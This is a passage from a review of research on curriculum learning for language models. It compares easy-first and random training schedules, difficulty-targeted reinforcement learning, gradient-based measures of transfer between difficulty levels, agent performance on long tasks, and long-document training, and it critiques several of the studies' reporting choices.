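They compared random order with four schedules. One moved from the easiest level to the hardest, and another did the reverse. The third started with the easiest level and added harder ones, while the fourth started with the hardest and added easier ones. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of worked solutions.

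No schedule consistently beat random order, even on problems harder than those in training. The models' answers were also about the same length under every schedule. The training method mattered more. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on the harder problems when a model had some initial ability, whereas imitation sometimes reduced it.

Like the students in the scrambled-frame studies, most of the models could learn something from the examples in any order. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, already solved 98% of the five-step arithmetic problems, so a curriculum had little room to improve its accuracy.

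### Why the two studies disagree

Motwani and colleagues' model had almost no signal from long problems at the start, while Mordig and colleagues' models had plenty, but this only partly explains why their results differ. On problems that combined ten facts, the hardest in the training set, Mordig and colleagues' smallest Llama model began at 4%, about where Motwani and colleagues' model began on chains of five. It reached 94% with both random and easy-first order. On problems with eleven facts, which it had never practised, it went from 2% to 93% with random order and 88% with easy-first order. The easier problems in the mixture were enough for it to start learning.

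The random mixture in *h1* is a suspiciously weak comparison. Motwani and colleagues say it gave no improvement, but accuracy on chains of two fell from 35% to 13%. Their theory predicts that a mixture slows learning, not that it reduces ability. Something probably went wrong in that run, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit a mixture of lengths. The curriculum had some protection from such failures because each stage started from the best version of the model so far.

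Differences in the budgets could also matter. With one chain per update and 1,000 updates, the random mixture had about 200 updates at each length. If a mixture takes five times as long, as the theory predicts, it would have been far behind when training stopped. Wu and colleagues' image classifiers also gained from seeing easy examples first only when the budget was short. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that order may affect how quickly a model learns, which they did not measure. They equalised the number of updates rather than the amount of computing, and shorter problems need less computing.

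Problems also get longer in different ways in these studies. In Mordig and colleagues' arithmetic chains, each added step is another inference of a familiar kind. In *h1*, each added step is an entire word problem with its own story and several operations, and the steps share only the need to carry an answer forward. Each new level in *h1* is therefore a larger jump, which could make the order of the levels more important.

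To settle the question, someone would have to train a model on a random mixture of *h1*'s chains, with settings chosen for that mixture, for at least five times as long. If the mixture caught up, the curriculum's advantage would be speed. At present, the evidence that chained problems help is much stronger than the evidence that they must be presented in order of increasing length.

### When easy problems get in the way

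In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues tested which problems to include in training and how to order them. One task was Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They divided the Blocksworld problems by plan length into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard.

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nothing from the hard problems alone, and nothing useful from the hard and medium problems together. With easy problems added, it solved 56% of the easy level but still no hard problems. Once the random mixture also included trivial problems, it solved 21% of the hard ones. This is a clear case of reach, and it shows that leaving out the lowest level can block progress on harder ones.

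The table shows how the same model did on the hard level under different schedules. In the second task, Countdown, the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, and the level depends on how many operations this takes.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| One level at a time, easiest first | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| Gradual: fast and broad | 32.9% | 18.9% |
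| Gradual: medium | 10.5% | 41.0% |
| Gradual: slow and narrow | 2.0% | 17.1% |
| Gradual over the whole run | 0.0% | 15.8% |

Strict order was much worse than random order on Blocksworld, and worse still with a Llama model, which solved every trivial problem but none at any other level. With random order, the same model solved 39% of the hard problems. Parashar and colleagues think that a model trained too long on trivial problems settles into short answers that work only there, then earns no reward on longer problems and so has no way to unlearn those answers. Strict order also caused forgetting in the Qwen model, which ended up solving 46% of the trivial problems instead of 98%.

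Their remedy is to phase out the easy problems early. The fast schedule begins with about 69% trivial problems and 29% easy ones. After a sixteenth of the training, trivial problems make up about 7%, and most of the rest are easy or medium. By the end, about 69% are hard. The levels overlap, so the model never moves abruptly from one to the next.

Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three adjustable schedules for each task, which makes the headline results look more impressive than they are. The fast schedule was best on Blocksworld but barely better than random order on Countdown, where the medium schedule was best by a wide margin. Someone training a model wouldn't know in advance which to use. The paper also gives two scores for the random mixture on Blocksworld, 21.1% and 26.3%, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

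On a set of even harder problems kept out of training, the best schedule scored 7.3% in Blocksworld and 19.2% in Countdown, compared with 5.3% and 9.2% for random order. Better scheduling can apparently improve generalisation to harder problems, though the scores remained low.

### How large a step to take

A curriculum could also keep the difficulty at the level that gives the clearest signal. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered each problem eight times, and the problems were grouped into five overlapping levels by the number of correct answers. Problems at the easiest level had five to seven correct answers, and those at the hardest had one to three. Because the levels are based on success rate rather than length, the method applies to long problems only to the extent that they are harder.

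The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| All problems, ordinary training | 64.4% |
| Fixed order, set by difficulty before training | 65.2% |
| Medium level throughout (three to five correct) | 64.5% |
| Rising to the fourth level (two to four correct) | 65.9% |
| Rising to the fifth level (one to three correct) | 64.1% |

Moving past medium difficulty raised scores in all three runs, but moving on to the hardest level then lowered them by more than they had risen. The differences are small. The 1.4-point gap between the fourth level and constant medium difficulty is about 19 of the test's 1,319 problems. However, Li and colleagues gave the first three methods an advantage by reporting the best test score each reached during training, but chose the fourth-level model without looking at the test.

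Every problem used at the hardest level had at least one right and one wrong answer, so a complete lack of signal can't explain the drop there. Some of the few correct answers to a hard problem may have been lucky, which would teach the model the wrong reasoning. Alternatively, the model may have trained past its best point, in which case more training at the previous level might have hurt it too.

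Difficulty also changed quickly as the model learned. Only about a fifth of the problems that began at the medium level were still at that level at the end. In the fixed order, the model's success rate on one group of problems rose from 40% before training to 56% by the time training reached them. Yet the fixed order did nearly as well as the best adaptive one, so updating the difficulty estimates may not help much.

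### Measuring whether one level helps another

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, looked for a way to predict which schedule will work. They trained models to imitate solutions, so a lack of rewards was not an issue. Easy-first order did best on Sudoku, scoring 20.5% against 16.4% for random order. On word problems ranked by the number of reasoning steps, the best schedule was easy-first with half of each stage drawn at random. Random order did best on programming problems. The Sudoku test had 1,000 puzzles, but the other two had only 200 problems each, so gaps of three or four points there could easily be chance.

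Their measure compares the updates that two levels call for. Let g_i be the gradient for level i, which gives the direction in which the model's error on that level changes fastest. For a small update on level j, the effect on level i, relative to training on level i itself, is

Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i).

A value of 1 means that practice on level j helps level i as much as practice on level i itself would. A value of 0 means that it has no effect on level i, and a negative value means that it does harm. For example, if g_i = (2, 0) and g_j = (1, 3), the value is 0.5, so an update on level j helps level i half as much as an update on level i would.

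On Sudoku, training on the hardest level greatly improved performance on the easier ones, so the model could safely stop practising them. The effect was much weaker on the other two tasks, where the model needed to keep practising easy problems. Ding and Ye built a schedule that recalculates the measure every 25 updates and brings back the levels that benefit least from current training. Training with this schedule gave the highest scores on all three tasks: 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on the word problems and 61.9% on programming.

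These measurements show how training on hard problems affects performance on easy ones, so they explain forgetting better than progress. Testing whether short problems prepare a model for long ones requires the opposite measurement, the effect of an easy update on the hard level. A negative value would show directly that training on easy problems was harming performance on hard ones. The measure also describes only one small update, so it can't reveal a habit that takes hundreds of updates to form.

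### Agents on longer tasks

An agent's task can grow in length while each action stays simple. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that required 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At every step, the model chose between two suggested actions, and a tool carried out its choice.

After being trained to imitate correct actions on four-step tasks, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters completed all 20 new four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. When Nie and colleagues placed it in correct intermediate states of the 16-step tasks, it chose the right action after the fourth step 50.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

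Long tasks were hard for the model because each operation added another table to its input, not because of the number of steps itself. When Nie and colleagues showed the same model only the contents of the tables needed for the next action, it completed 18 of the 20 longest tasks without further training. Its accuracy after the fourth step was 98.3%.

A second experiment separated the effect of the display from that of task length. In all three training runs, models trained on 16-step tasks with the reduced display completed all 50 new tasks with that display, and none when shown every table. Like the Sudoku solvers that worked from short summaries, these models could continue for many steps as long as each step resembled those in training.

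Choosing the tables for the reduced display requires knowing the correct next action, so the display is a diagnostic tool rather than a practical method. Training with the two most recent tables doesn't require that knowledge, but it also gave poor results when all the tables were visible. The effect may depend on the model and the task. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 16 of 20 of the longest tasks with every table visible and no special training. The pattern was also different in simulated science experiments.

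Other recent work varies the length of the training tasks. In *From Player to Master* (2026), game-playing agents trained on five-turn episodes improved more steadily over long play than agents trained on two-turn episodes, and the gap widened as play continued. However, training on longer tasks does not always help. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that command-line agents gave up too soon after training on short records and kept working unnecessarily after training on very long ones. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a high fixed limit on the number of interactions helped with tasks involving several apps but made training unstable on another set of tasks.

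These studies concern how long the training tasks should be and don't test whether short ones should come first. *Depth Before Breadth* does use a curriculum, but in reverse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether reliability over long tasks scales at all.

### Longer documents are a different problem

A curriculum may also lengthen the text that a model reads without lengthening the solution. Qiu, Xie and colleagues, in *FinLCR*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions about company finances. Two of their tests contain the same questions, but one supplies the relevant passage and the other a full report of up to 128,000 tokens. The calculation is the same in both, but the model must also find the figures in the long version.

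Qiu and colleagues trained a model first on texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, then on reports of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They also removed questions that the original model answered correctly less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on the full reports rose from 42.5% to 47.3%.

Putting short texts first helped with both sets of training questions, but it raised the model clearly above its original score only with the selected set. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of questions about long documents.

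| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| All questions, mixed lengths | 39.3% |
| All questions, short texts first | 40.5% |
| Selected questions, mixed lengths | 38.7% |
| Selected questions, short texts first | 42.6% |

Training on short texts alone reached 41.8%, so the long reports added less than a point to this average.

On the paired questions, accuracy with the relevant passage supplied rose from 68.4% to 69.2% after the first stage and 69.3% after the second. With the full report, it rose from 43.4% to 44.4% and then 47.0%. The second stage hardly changed the model's ability to do the calculation but made it better at finding the right figures. The share of questions on which its reasoning referred to the correct evidence rose from 76.0% to 77.9% in that stage.
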